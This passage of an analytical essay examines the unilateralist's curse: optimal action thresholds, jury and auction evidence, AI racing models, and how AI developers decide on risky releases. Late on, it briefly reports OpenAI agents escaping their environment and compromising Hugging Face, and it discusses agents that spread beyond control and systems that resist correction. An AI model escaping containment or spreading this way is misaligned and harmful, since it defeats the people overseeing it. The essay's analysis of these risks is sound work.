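| 5 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 82% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

For five actors, the higher threshold cuts the chance of taking the bad step from 58% to 8%, but they miss a good step about 5% of the time, which would almost never happen with a threshold of zero. With the best thresholds, adding actors also makes the group more reliable rather than less.

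Seeing all the estimates works better still, because the actors can then average out their private errors. An actor whose own estimate is +2 has reason to lower it after seeing that the other four average −1. Once all five actors see the same estimates and weigh them in the same way, none is more optimistic than the rest, so it no longer matters that any one of them can act alone.

### What each actor has to know

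In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start from the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on, then those probabilities must be equal. Bostrom and colleagues cite this result but doubt how far it applies to real disputes, since people often start from different priors and may be unable to make their honest estimates known. Using a threshold avoids the need to communicate but requires a good deal of knowledge.

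Each actor needs to know roughly how many others could act. If ten actors each believe that there is only one other, they will all use a threshold of 0.54, and at least one will take a step worth −1 about 47% of the time, compared with 6% at the correct threshold. Actors can easily make this mistake when the existence of other projects is secret.

The other actors also have to reason the same way. If four of five actors keep a threshold of zero, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them takes the step. Even if the fifth never acts, the total chance falls only from 58% to 50%.

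An actor's best threshold also depends on how cautious it expects the others to be. With two actors, the best reply to someone who uses a threshold of zero is 0.84. But someone with a threshold of 0.84 would turn down many good steps, so their refusal is weaker evidence against this one, and the best reply is only 0.41. The next replies are 0.61 and 0.51, and they eventually settle at 0.54. Actors who stop partway through this reasoning will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

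Shared errors weaken the evidence from other people's refusals. If half the variance of each error is shared, the best threshold for five actors falls from 1.13 to about 0.81. At that threshold, they take a step worth −1 about 12% of the time and miss one worth +1 equally often. If they acted on the average of all five estimates, both rates would still be about 10%. In this case, careful reasoning achieves most of what full communication could, but both achieve less than they would if the errors were independent.

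Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the method is typically impractical. People only roughly approximate ideal reasoners, and the value of a real step is rarely a single number that different judges can compare. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact thresholds. Knowing which direction to adjust in requires much less precision, and an actor that remembers to ask why nobody else has acted is already following part of the advice.

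### Why acting on one's own judgment is unstable

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes what happens "if each agent acts on her own personal judgment". An online post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, argues that readers tend to overlook this condition. Rational actors with a shared goal would not behave as the paper's model assumes, though people often describe the curse as affecting any group of well-meaning actors. The post adapts a 1998 analysis of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer.

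In the example, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Any one of them can publish the discovery, which might help people developing defences or people who want a weapon. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is correct with the same known probability, such as 75%. All of them want the right outcome.

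Suppose each scientist plans to publish if her signal is favourable. A scientist with a favourable signal then considers the decisive case, in which everyone else has stayed silent and so must have had an unfavourable signal. Her own signal cancels one of theirs and the rest count against publication. With n scientists and signals of accuracy p, the chance that publication is good is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)).

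For five scientists and 75% accuracy, this probability is 1/28, or less than 4%. She should stay silent, even though her own signal was favourable and she has heard nothing from the others. In any group of three or more, a scientist who expects the others to follow the plan therefore has reason to abandon it, so the plan isn't an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense.

Always staying silent doesn't work either. If everyone follows that rule, the others' silence carries no information, so a scientist with a favourable signal is 75% confident that publication is good and should publish. When actors had estimates on a continuous scale, they could settle on a threshold between the extremes. Here a signal is only favourable or unfavourable, so the solution is to randomise.

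Let a be the chance that a scientist with a favourable signal publishes, while those with an unfavourable one stay silent. For 15 scientists with 75% accuracy, a scientist with a favourable signal is indifferent when

0.75 · (1 − 0.75a)^14 = 0.25 · (1 − 0.25a)^14.

The left side is proportional to the chance that publication is good, her signal is favourable and the other 14 are silent. The right side is proportional to the chance that publication is bad under the same conditions. Solving the equation gives about 0.15, so someone with a favourable signal would publish only about 15% of the time.

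### What rational randomising achieves

The next table follows the same rule for groups of different sizes. The final row uses the limit formulas from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's analysis.

| Actors | Chance of acting on a favourable signal | Group acts in a bad case | Group holds back in a good case | Group acts in a bad case if everyone follows their own signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
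| 3 | 70% | 44% | 11% | 58% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 76% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 99% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 42% | 19% | 100% |

Rational actors avoid the near certainty of a mistake that the simple model predicts for large groups. As the group grows, each member becomes less likely to act, at a rate that almost exactly offsets the extra members. In a bad case, the average number of scientists who publish by mistake settles at about 0.55. The limits are

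1 − ((1 − p)/p)^((1 − p)/(2p − 1))

for acting in a bad case and

((1 − p)/p)^(p/(2p − 1))

for holding back in a good one. With p at 0.75, they come to 1 − (1/3)^0.5, or 42%, and (1/3)^1.5, or 19%.

The post describes rational unilateralists as "still rather lousy". Since good and bad cases are equally common, a group of 15 is wrong about 30% of the time, whereas one scientist deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time. A majority vote among the same 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The post also notes other equilibria. In one, a single scientist follows her signal and the rest always stay silent, which lowers the error rate to 25%, but the scientists would need a way to settle who decides.

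The limits depend heavily on accuracy and on what the actors have at stake. With 90% accuracy, a very large group acts in 24% of bad cases and holds back in 8% of good ones. If accuracy stays at 75% but publishing wrongly does enough damage that the scientists want to be at least 70% sure, they publish in only 12% of bad cases but hold back in 69% of good ones.

In the model with bell-shaped errors, by contrast, careful actors keep improving as the group grows, because one actor's evidence can be very strong. An estimate of +4 is rare but can outweigh many refusals, so actors can wait for evidence of that strength. A scientist whose signal is right 75% of the time never has evidence that strong, however carefully they reason.

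Evidence that an AI system is ready may often be of the weaker kind. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, for example, a safer system is barely more likely than a riskier one to pass a single test. Very high estimates can also come from faulty measurements, as in the earlier example where a score of +3 was a worse sign than +1. A high threshold would then mostly let through developers whose tests had gone wrong.

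### How people decide when one is enough

The experiments of Lewis and colleagues, in which people acted too often, suggest that real decision-makers don't usually come close to the rational threshold by instinct or experience. In a real case the researchers cite, one team was enough to synthesise horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and publish its genome, when others might have refrained because of the risk that someone would misuse it.

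The experiments used hypothetical scenarios for professionals, who also included lawyers and judges, and games that members of the public played for money. Three supplementary studies added 847 participants. The scenarios show how professionals say they would respond to situations in their field. The games are more artificial, but they allow an exact comparison with the rational strategy.

In *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of these games, a reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each member of the group receives a private hint that points to one box, and is told the chance that the hint is correct, which ranges from 51% to 100%. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Members can't communicate, and each chooses in advance how strong a hint for B must be for them to insist on it.

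A lone player should follow any hint, since even a 51% hint is better than none. In a group, a player should consider the case where nobody else has insisted on B, which makes it less likely that B holds the reward. The rational threshold therefore rises with group size. The table compares this threshold with the average thresholds implied by the formula Baldava fitted to the experimental data, for rewards of one cent and one dollar.

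| Group size | Rational threshold | People's average, one cent | People's average, one dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 80% |
| 40 | 96% | 77% | 81% |

In groups of three, people are about as cautious as they should be, or slightly more so. But they barely adjust as the group grows, even though the rational threshold rises by more than 20 points. If all 40 members of a group used a threshold of 77%, they would wrongly open B in about 89% of the rounds where A held the reward. At the rational threshold, they would do so in about 6% of those rounds.

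The averages also hide large differences between people. In the simulation, thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so about one person in six would act on a hint weaker than about 63%. A large group will nearly always contain several such people, and any one of them can decide for everybody. These thresholds are approximations, and a game about boxes can't show how people would judge a real danger. But the players only needed to notice that more people could act and become more cautious in response, and they mostly failed to do so.

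Participants' reluctance to bear sole responsibility for a bad outcome did reduce mistaken actions when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The effect of the larger reward in Baldava's formula fits this finding. People required a hint about four points stronger when a dollar was at stake, even though the size of the reward raises the cost of both mistakes equally and so doesn't change the rational threshold.

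Fear of blame is an unreliable substitute for reasoning about the decisive case. It was most useful in small groups with high stakes, but large groups need extra caution the most. It can also stop someone from taking a good step.

Caviola, one of the researchers, lists the study under a different subtitle, *Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning*. This diagnosis seems fair, at least for the game, since the players shared a goal and knew the odds. But a short explanation might not be enough to change their behaviour, because the required reasoning is indirect and starts with players assuming something they haven't observed.

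### Evidence from juries and auctions

When a jury must be unanimous to convict, any juror can block a conviction. A juror's vote is decisive only if all the others vote to convict, and their votes suggest that the defendant is guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a rational juror may therefore vote to convict despite private doubts, so requiring unanimity can protect the innocent less than it appears to.

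*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2000 experiment by Serena Guarnaschelli and colleagues, who found that individual participants did respond to this logic. The theory predicted group verdicts less well. This is some evidence that people don't need training in game theory to take the decisive case into account. But a unilateral actor needs the group's outcome to be right, so the weaker match at the group level is a serious limitation.

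Having the deciding vote can also influence people for reasons unrelated to evidence. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, studied groups that can fail to reach any decision, as a hung jury does. They found that voters who could tip the outcome voted to avoid such a failure. Such voters may be focused on ending the deadlock and may pay little attention to what the other votes imply about the facts.

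The post also cites a 2003 study in which Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues examined companies bidding in US federal auctions, and describes the companies' behaviour as impressively rational. The research on oil leases that Thaler reviewed was less favourable. Oil companies bid repeatedly, employ specialists and lose their own money when they overpay. Their success shows that organisations can learn to allow for selection, but it is weaker evidence about a decision that an actor faces only once and that mostly harms other people if it goes wrong.

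### When individual caution is worth the trouble

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, accepted the argument for lowering one's estimate but questioned how often anyone needs to do it. He pointed out that societies have institutions that tolerate individual error and sometimes depend on it. For example, a scientist who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should normally send it on for testing even if the program flags possible side effects. Later stages of development exist to find such problems, and stopping every doubtful molecule at the start would lose good drugs.

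He makes a similar point about entrepreneurs. Someone who starts a company that most people consider worthless is probably too optimistic about their chance of success, as the warning about the most optimistic judge suggests. It may still be good for society that many people try, because most failures are limited and a few successes are valuable. These cases lack a condition that the model requires for the curse, because one person's decision to begin doesn't settle whether a harmful product reaches everyone.

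Armstrong identifies three situations in which people shouldn't count on institutions to catch their mistakes: rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. For example, research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them carries a small risk of an extreme disaster. The scientists involved defended it by citing the usual internal reviews and the value of knowledge, but nobody had designed those reviews for a risk of that size. There is also little data on such disasters, so people's estimates rest on different models and can vary widely, which strengthens the curse.

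Leaded petrol is his example of a poorly regulated product. Governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect or control pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol should have been far more careful than someone whose mistakes a regulator would catch. Among new technologies, he worries most about products that a large company can give to so many people at once that regulation comes too late. He writes that such a company may still be right to go ahead, but it shouldn't rely on its first judgment alone.

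Armstrong thought in 2016 that AI did not yet combine all three features but would in the future. If he is right, developers need the kind of caution that participants in the experiments mostly failed to show, and they need it before other institutions can make up for a lack of it.

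## Whether AI developers fit the model

AI developers only partly fit the model of the unilateralist's curse, which assumes a shared goal, differing estimates and the power to act alone. People in the industry disagree about the danger of advanced AI, but their companies also compete for money and influence, and a mistaken release can sometimes be reversed.

### What insiders said in 2026

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In a June interview with Reed (2026), he said the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. The companies train models to have a good character, use AI systems to help supervise AI systems, and monitor the results closely. Irving thinks this could work but sees no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that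 aren't yet superintelligent.

Several people still at the companies were at least as worried in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His colleague Dean Ball thought a loss of control was "entirely possible" if nobody acted. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said that neither company was acting responsibly.

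These statements can't serve as five estimates of V, because none of them compares releasing a particular system today with waiting. Only Hubinger gives a number, and it covers all AI over ten years. Pachocki is judging the pace of development, and Irving is judging the quality of an argument. Hubinger also endorsed Coxon's warning while defending Anthropic as trying its best. The two seem to agree about the danger but disagree about how well the company is responding.

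A company may also base its decision on an estimate that differs from those of its staff. At Anthropic, two people make the decision, and an employee's social media post has no formal role in the process.

Irving's disagreement with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is closer to what the model requires. Irving recalls that in 2018 or 2019 Amodei already expected an AI system trained on good behaviour to generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving expects an abrupt change when systems pass human level, and he trusts generalisation less, partly because of his experience with a DeepMind system called Sparrow. It had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

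The basic model assumes new errors at every step, but a disagreement that has lasted for years carries over from one step to the next. Suppose five developers consider three successive steps, each worth −1, with a typical error of 1. If the errors are new each time, at least one developer takes at least one of the steps about 93% of the time. If each developer keeps the same error throughout, this happens 58% of the time. Lasting disagreements therefore make a mistake somewhere in the series less likely, but a developer with an overly optimistic theory will repeat its mistake at every step.

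The companies' similar plans also suggest that they share some errors. Irving mentions that people who doubt that good behaviour will generalise may be less likely to work at these companies, which could make the companies' judgments more optimistic. He compares this to evaporative cooling. If staff estimates were right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone whose estimate was too pessimistic by more than 1 left, the remaining staff would be about 0.29 too optimistic on average. Coxon's departure fits this pattern, though Hubinger has stayed. Irving urges more safety researchers to leave for governments and nonprofits, which could strengthen outside scrutiny but make the companies' internal judgments more optimistic.

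### Racing without mistakes

Developers in a race may take a harmful step even if they all estimate the danger correctly, because holding back would let a rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an influential early model of this. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

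A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e at 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, all the teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s · e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε whenever the team wins, at an average cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

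s = μ / (e · n),

or at full safety if this figure exceeds 1. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If no team cared which one succeeded, none would benefit from cutting precautions. The unilateralist's model describes a group like that, with no enmity, whose members take harmful steps only through error. The racing teams, by contrast, know exactly how much risk they are running, so more accurate tests wouldn't make them more careful.

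The table also shows that the danger grows as teams learn more about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A later study of races for a dangerous military technology complicates this result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. Public information can therefore be less risky than private information.

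*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason to favour openness. It models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose once. A firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that the firms' behaviour depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, restraint is stable and perpetual racing is not. In between, either can happen. In this model, both firms know the risk. If they disagreed about it, a firm that underestimated it might race when accurate estimates would have led both to hold back. Differing estimates could therefore start a race as well as cause a single bad release.

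### Rivals and recklessness

The most reckless competitor can determine how everyone behaves, even if it isn't mistaken about anything. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but a catastrophe follows if anyone's technology crosses an unknown danger level. The total risk therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a more careful player could loosen its own to match and win more often without adding any risk.

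In any stable outcome, all players have equally loose restrictions, and the player who values winning most determines which levels of restriction can be stable. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but the players differ in what they want, so they could share all their evidence and still behave as before.

More competitors make matters somewhat better in this model. The incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five, because one player's small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Each firm devotes more of its resources to speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, they race to build AI with broad human-level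 abilities even though its expected value to them is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Polborn helped write both papers, so the difference comes from their assumptions. In the unilateralist's model, an additional actor always makes a harmful step more likely. The number of AI companies is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless we also know whether errors or rivalry matter more and what form the rivalry takes.

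Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of AI developers' haste comes from competition. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they chose a common pace in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

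At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. A lab driven only by impatience and disregard for the harm to other labs would skip that month only if the delay reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the wish to beat the others has to account for the rest. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race this fast. The result therefore shows how strong the wish to win would have to be, without measuring it at real companies.

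### Going first because rivals seem less safe

A developer can also race for the sake of safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "benevolent preemption" for acting first in the belief that a rival would be more dangerous. Let V here stand for the prize from a safe system, I for the cost of building it and D for the harm from a catastrophe. Write p for the developer's chance of deploying safely and q for the rival's. If the winner takes everything, going first is worth

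pV − (1 − p)D − I

to the developer, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − q)D. The difference is

pV − I + (p − q)D.

If both are equally safe, the last term is zero and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision, since the developer faces the same risk either way. If the developer believes itself safer, the last term, which the paper calls the "saviour premium", is positive and grows with D.

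If the prize is 5, the cost is 1 and a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, a developer that gives itself a 90% chance of deploying safely expects −6.5 from deploying. That is worse than the zero it would get if nobody deployed. But if it gives its rival only an 80% chance, it expects −20 from the rival's deployment, so deploying first seems better by 13.5. The saviour premium accounts for 10 of that difference.

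This reasoning assumes that the rival will certainly go ahead if the developer waits. If the chance of that is below about one in three, waiting is better even on these figures. This threshold depends heavily on the developer's belief that it is safer than the rival. If the rival is in fact equally safe, its deployment would cause a loss of 10 instead of 20, and going first makes sense only if the chance that the rival goes ahead exceeds 65%. A developer that puts the chance at one half would wait if it judged the rival correctly, but goes ahead because it thinks the rival is less safe.

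A developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals is also subject to selection. Suppose five developers are equally safe, and each misjudges its advantage over the others, typically by five percentage points, with independent errors. There is a 97% chance that at least one thinks itself safer than the rest, and the largest imagined advantage averages about 5.8 points. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the developer that imagines this advantage estimates a saviour premium of nearly 6 when the true premium is zero. So the developer with the strongest safety motive for going first has probably overestimated its advantage, even if no developer is vain. Developers also know their own precautions in detail and their rivals' mostly from outside, which leaves room for large errors.

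*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Amodei has argued for being at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to others. Both fit the description fairly well. The paper reports Altman's argument that AI led by a democratic country is the only protection against authoritarian alternatives. This is at least partly a view about who should hold power, so it may reflect different values more than a different estimate of safety.

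Governments reason in similar ways. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race because a healthy lead could later give it time for safety work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues, however, that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American government with a lead would probably not use it for safety.

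Another central uncertainty is therefore what a rival would do if a developer held back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. In the model, a pause by both can be in each state's interest if they think losing control would be costly enough. The size of the catastrophe matters again here because the states can avoid it by both pausing. But for some parameter values, each state would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same, and for others, the leader pauses while the weaker state races to catch up.

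### Errors and private gain together

Racing and the unilateralist's curse can reinforce each other. Suppose five developers are considering a step, and each would accept up to 1 unit of harm to the world for the private benefit of being first. Each then goes ahead whenever its estimate of the step's value to the world exceeds −1 instead of zero. The table shows how often at least one developer takes the step, both without errors in the estimates and with independent errors of 1.

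| True value of the step | Errors but no private gain | Private gain but no errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 100% | over 99% |
| −2 | 11% | 0% | 58% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 0% | 11% |

None of these developers would knowingly take a step worth −2, which is too harmful even for them, and errors alone would seldom lead to it. When developers both make errors and are willing to accept some harm, it happens more often than not. Perfect tests would prevent that step but not the step worth −0.5, which these developers would take even knowing the harm.

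The evidence on whether rivalry or differing estimates of the danger matters more is indirect. Some leaders warn of catastrophe while investing heavily, which rivalry explains more easily. If differing estimates were the whole explanation, the companies that press ahead would be those whose leaders think the danger is small.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) supports the same conclusion, though less firmly than its title suggests. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

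People chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest predictor was the opponent's last move. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were roughly 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind was less certain, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the game doesn't show how people behave when a disaster would harm everyone.

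Sceptics offer a simpler account, in which companies want profits and market share, many of their executives think the risk is low or the benefits enormous, and nobody is forced to race. One test is whether developers support limits that would bind their rivals as well as themselves. A company that was simply confident in its product would have little reason to support such limits, but one that felt forced to race might welcome them. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development, which is some evidence for the racing account. But public support is easy to give, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's lobbying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

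Commercial motives probably explain more of the general pace of AI development than differing estimates do. The estimates matter more when a company decides whether a particular system is ready, because even a company that wants to win has a strong interest in avoiding a disaster that would destroy it too.

### What one developer can settle alone

One developer's decision to release a model usually isn't final. A company that offers a chatbot through its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if problems appear, though the release may do harm in the meantime and push rivals to hurry. The decision becomes final if the company publishes the model itself for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies.

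Decisions to give AI systems authority vary in the same way. A company can let an AI system train its successors without anyone else's consent, and outsiders may not find out until later. Handing a system control of a country's courts or army would take the cooperation of many people, any of whom might object, so the unilateralist's curse applies less directly. Either decision may become hard to reverse once the system can resist correction or people depend on it. Irving points out that developers notice and try again when an experiment produces a model that is too weak, but they may have no second chance after a serious failure of alignment.

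OpenAI's experience in 2026 falls between these cases. Its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development work in response. The safeguards had failed, but the company could still respond to the failure. Ball worries about agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. A pause at the company that built such agents would not stop them.

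The Manhattan Project faced an irreversible decision of this kind. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. As Polborn recounts, Hans Bethe was convinced that this couldn't happen, but others were less sure. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had exceeded about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on.

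These physicists shared a goal but differed in their estimates, and one project could decide the outcome for the whole world. The test did no such damage, so the optimists were right. But Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could bound the probability so exactly, because the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers later chose a wrong one when they assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in an early hydrogen bomb's fuel was nearly inert, and the bomb exploded with two and a half times the calculated force.

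The number of developers who can take an irreversible step changes over time. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, might be enough to slow development. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at general AI, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these were likely to reach the frontier, but a step only three developers can take today may be open to twelve once others catch up. If the step is worth −2, the chance that somebody takes it rises from about 7% to 24%.

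### If going ahead is usually right

The unilateralist's curse does little harm if most of the steps are good. For example, if each step is worth either +1 or −1 and actors' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, five independent actors do better on average than a single one when more than about 73% of the steps are good.

That condition may well hold for ordinary software. If a bad step did ten times as much damage and was no easier to recognise, the required share would rise to about 96%. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of the danger is unlikely to assume that steps toward superintelligence meet this standard, though someone who thinks the risk is negligible might. The objection therefore depends on the judgment in dispute.

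Armstrong (2016) raises a separate objection, that institutions absorb many such errors. One of his examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. It is cheap enough that most cities could probably afford it, so the simple model predicts that somebody will do it. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that a single city would do this over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries have learned to negotiate about such things. Negotiating also leads the parties to share information and estimates, which reduces the curse even though nobody designed the negotiations to do so.

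Courts are another of his examples. An overconfident lawyer faces an opposing lawyer, and neither has to be right for the trial to work. AI companies face some pressure of this kind from competitors, journalists and customers, who have good reason to publicise a flawed release.

The statements from 2026 suggest that the most advanced systems now fall under all three of Armstrong's exceptions: extreme dangers, weak regulation and new technology. In September, OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, which Ball called "the big issue", and it said that other companies were in the same position. Without public reports, competitors and journalists may never learn of errors they could otherwise correct.

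Armstrong's advice that small companies have less need to worry about the curse looks less safe for AI than it did in 2016. He reasoned that regulators could more easily rein in small companies' products after the fact, which holds when the harm grows with the number of customers. But a small company that publishes a dangerous model could do lasting damage with very few users.

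## Deferring to the judgment of a group

If no institution can repair a mistaken release afterwards, developers may still prevent it by letting a group decide instead of its most optimistic member. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who act for the common good when each of them could take a step, or block it, without the others. Each should become less willing to take or block a step alone, to the point where the unilateralist's curse could be expected to disappear if everyone followed the same policy. The group would then no longer take too many or too few steps because one member can settle the outcome.

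The principle sets a target but doesn't specify how to reach it. Actors can pool their evidence, adjust their beliefs, or keep their beliefs but defer to the group when they act.

### Three ways to follow the principle

Pooling evidence, when possible, works better than careful reasoning by each actor alone. But sharing takes time, and developers may not know who else could act. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous. For example, scientists who have found a way to make a virus airborne can't consult widely on whether to publish without revealing the method. People may also still disagree after they have all seen the same evidence.

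Even a brief consultation can help. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends asking whether others have had the same idea and, if so, why nobody has acted on it. It also suggests bargaining, in which an actor gives up a step it favours in return for something it values in another decision.

The second route is to lower one's own estimate by reasoning about the decisive case, as described above. This requires no communication, but participants in Lewis and colleagues' experiments mostly failed to do it.

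The third route is to defer in action only, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer can remain convinced that its model is ready, and say so, while leaving the decision to the group. This demands less of people's reasoning than the second route, and it keeps their opinions independent, which makes a later vote more informative.

### Norms for deferring

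Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic actor would remove the group's bias toward action. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately arbitrary example in which the tallest person able to take the step alone decides whether to take it. The tallest person is no more likely to be optimistic than anyone else. But the group would then depend on one person's judgment, and few people would accept the rule.

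A more acceptable norm is to follow existing laws and customs where they would prevent the curse if everyone obeyed them. Some customs are informal. For example, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. National laws work less well for steps with worldwide effects, because the country with the most favourable view is the most likely to allow them. If five governments judge a step independently and only one has to permit it, the curse applies to governments as it does to companies.

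Actors can create a suitable institution where none exists. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced broadly supported guidelines.

Actors can also hold a majority vote and abide by the result. If they can't communicate, each can imagine such a vote and act only if a majority would be in favour. This works well if they predict one another's votes accurately. But if a majority is opposed, and each of five actors independently has a 90% chance of predicting that correctly, there is still a 41% chance that at least one wrongly expects a majority in favour and goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues think even poor predictions would help somewhat, as long as the optimists realise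 that they are unusually optimistic.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares decision rules for five judges with independent errors of 1. Each judge approves a step if its estimate is positive, except in the row with a higher threshold.

| Rule | Bad step (−1) taken | Good step (+1) missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two must approve | 18% | 0.3% |
| Majority (three) | 3% | 3% |
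| Four must approve | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 58% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any one may act, threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 1% |

Each additional approval required makes a group less likely to take a bad step but more likely to reject a good one, and a majority rule balances the two risks. Averaging the judges' estimates does better still, because a vote ignores the strength of each opinion and counts estimates of +0.1 and +3 equally. Ignoring strength is an advantage, though, if one estimate is badly wrong. Suppose five judges assess a step worth −1, and a faulty test adds 20 to one judge's estimate. The average rises by 4 and the group almost certainly goes ahead, whereas a majority vote would approve the step only about 12% of the time.

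In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how many approvals an organisation should require when its members share a goal but make mistakes. A simple majority is best if members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and if an unscreened project would break even on average. When bad projects are more common or more harmful, the organisation should require more approvals.

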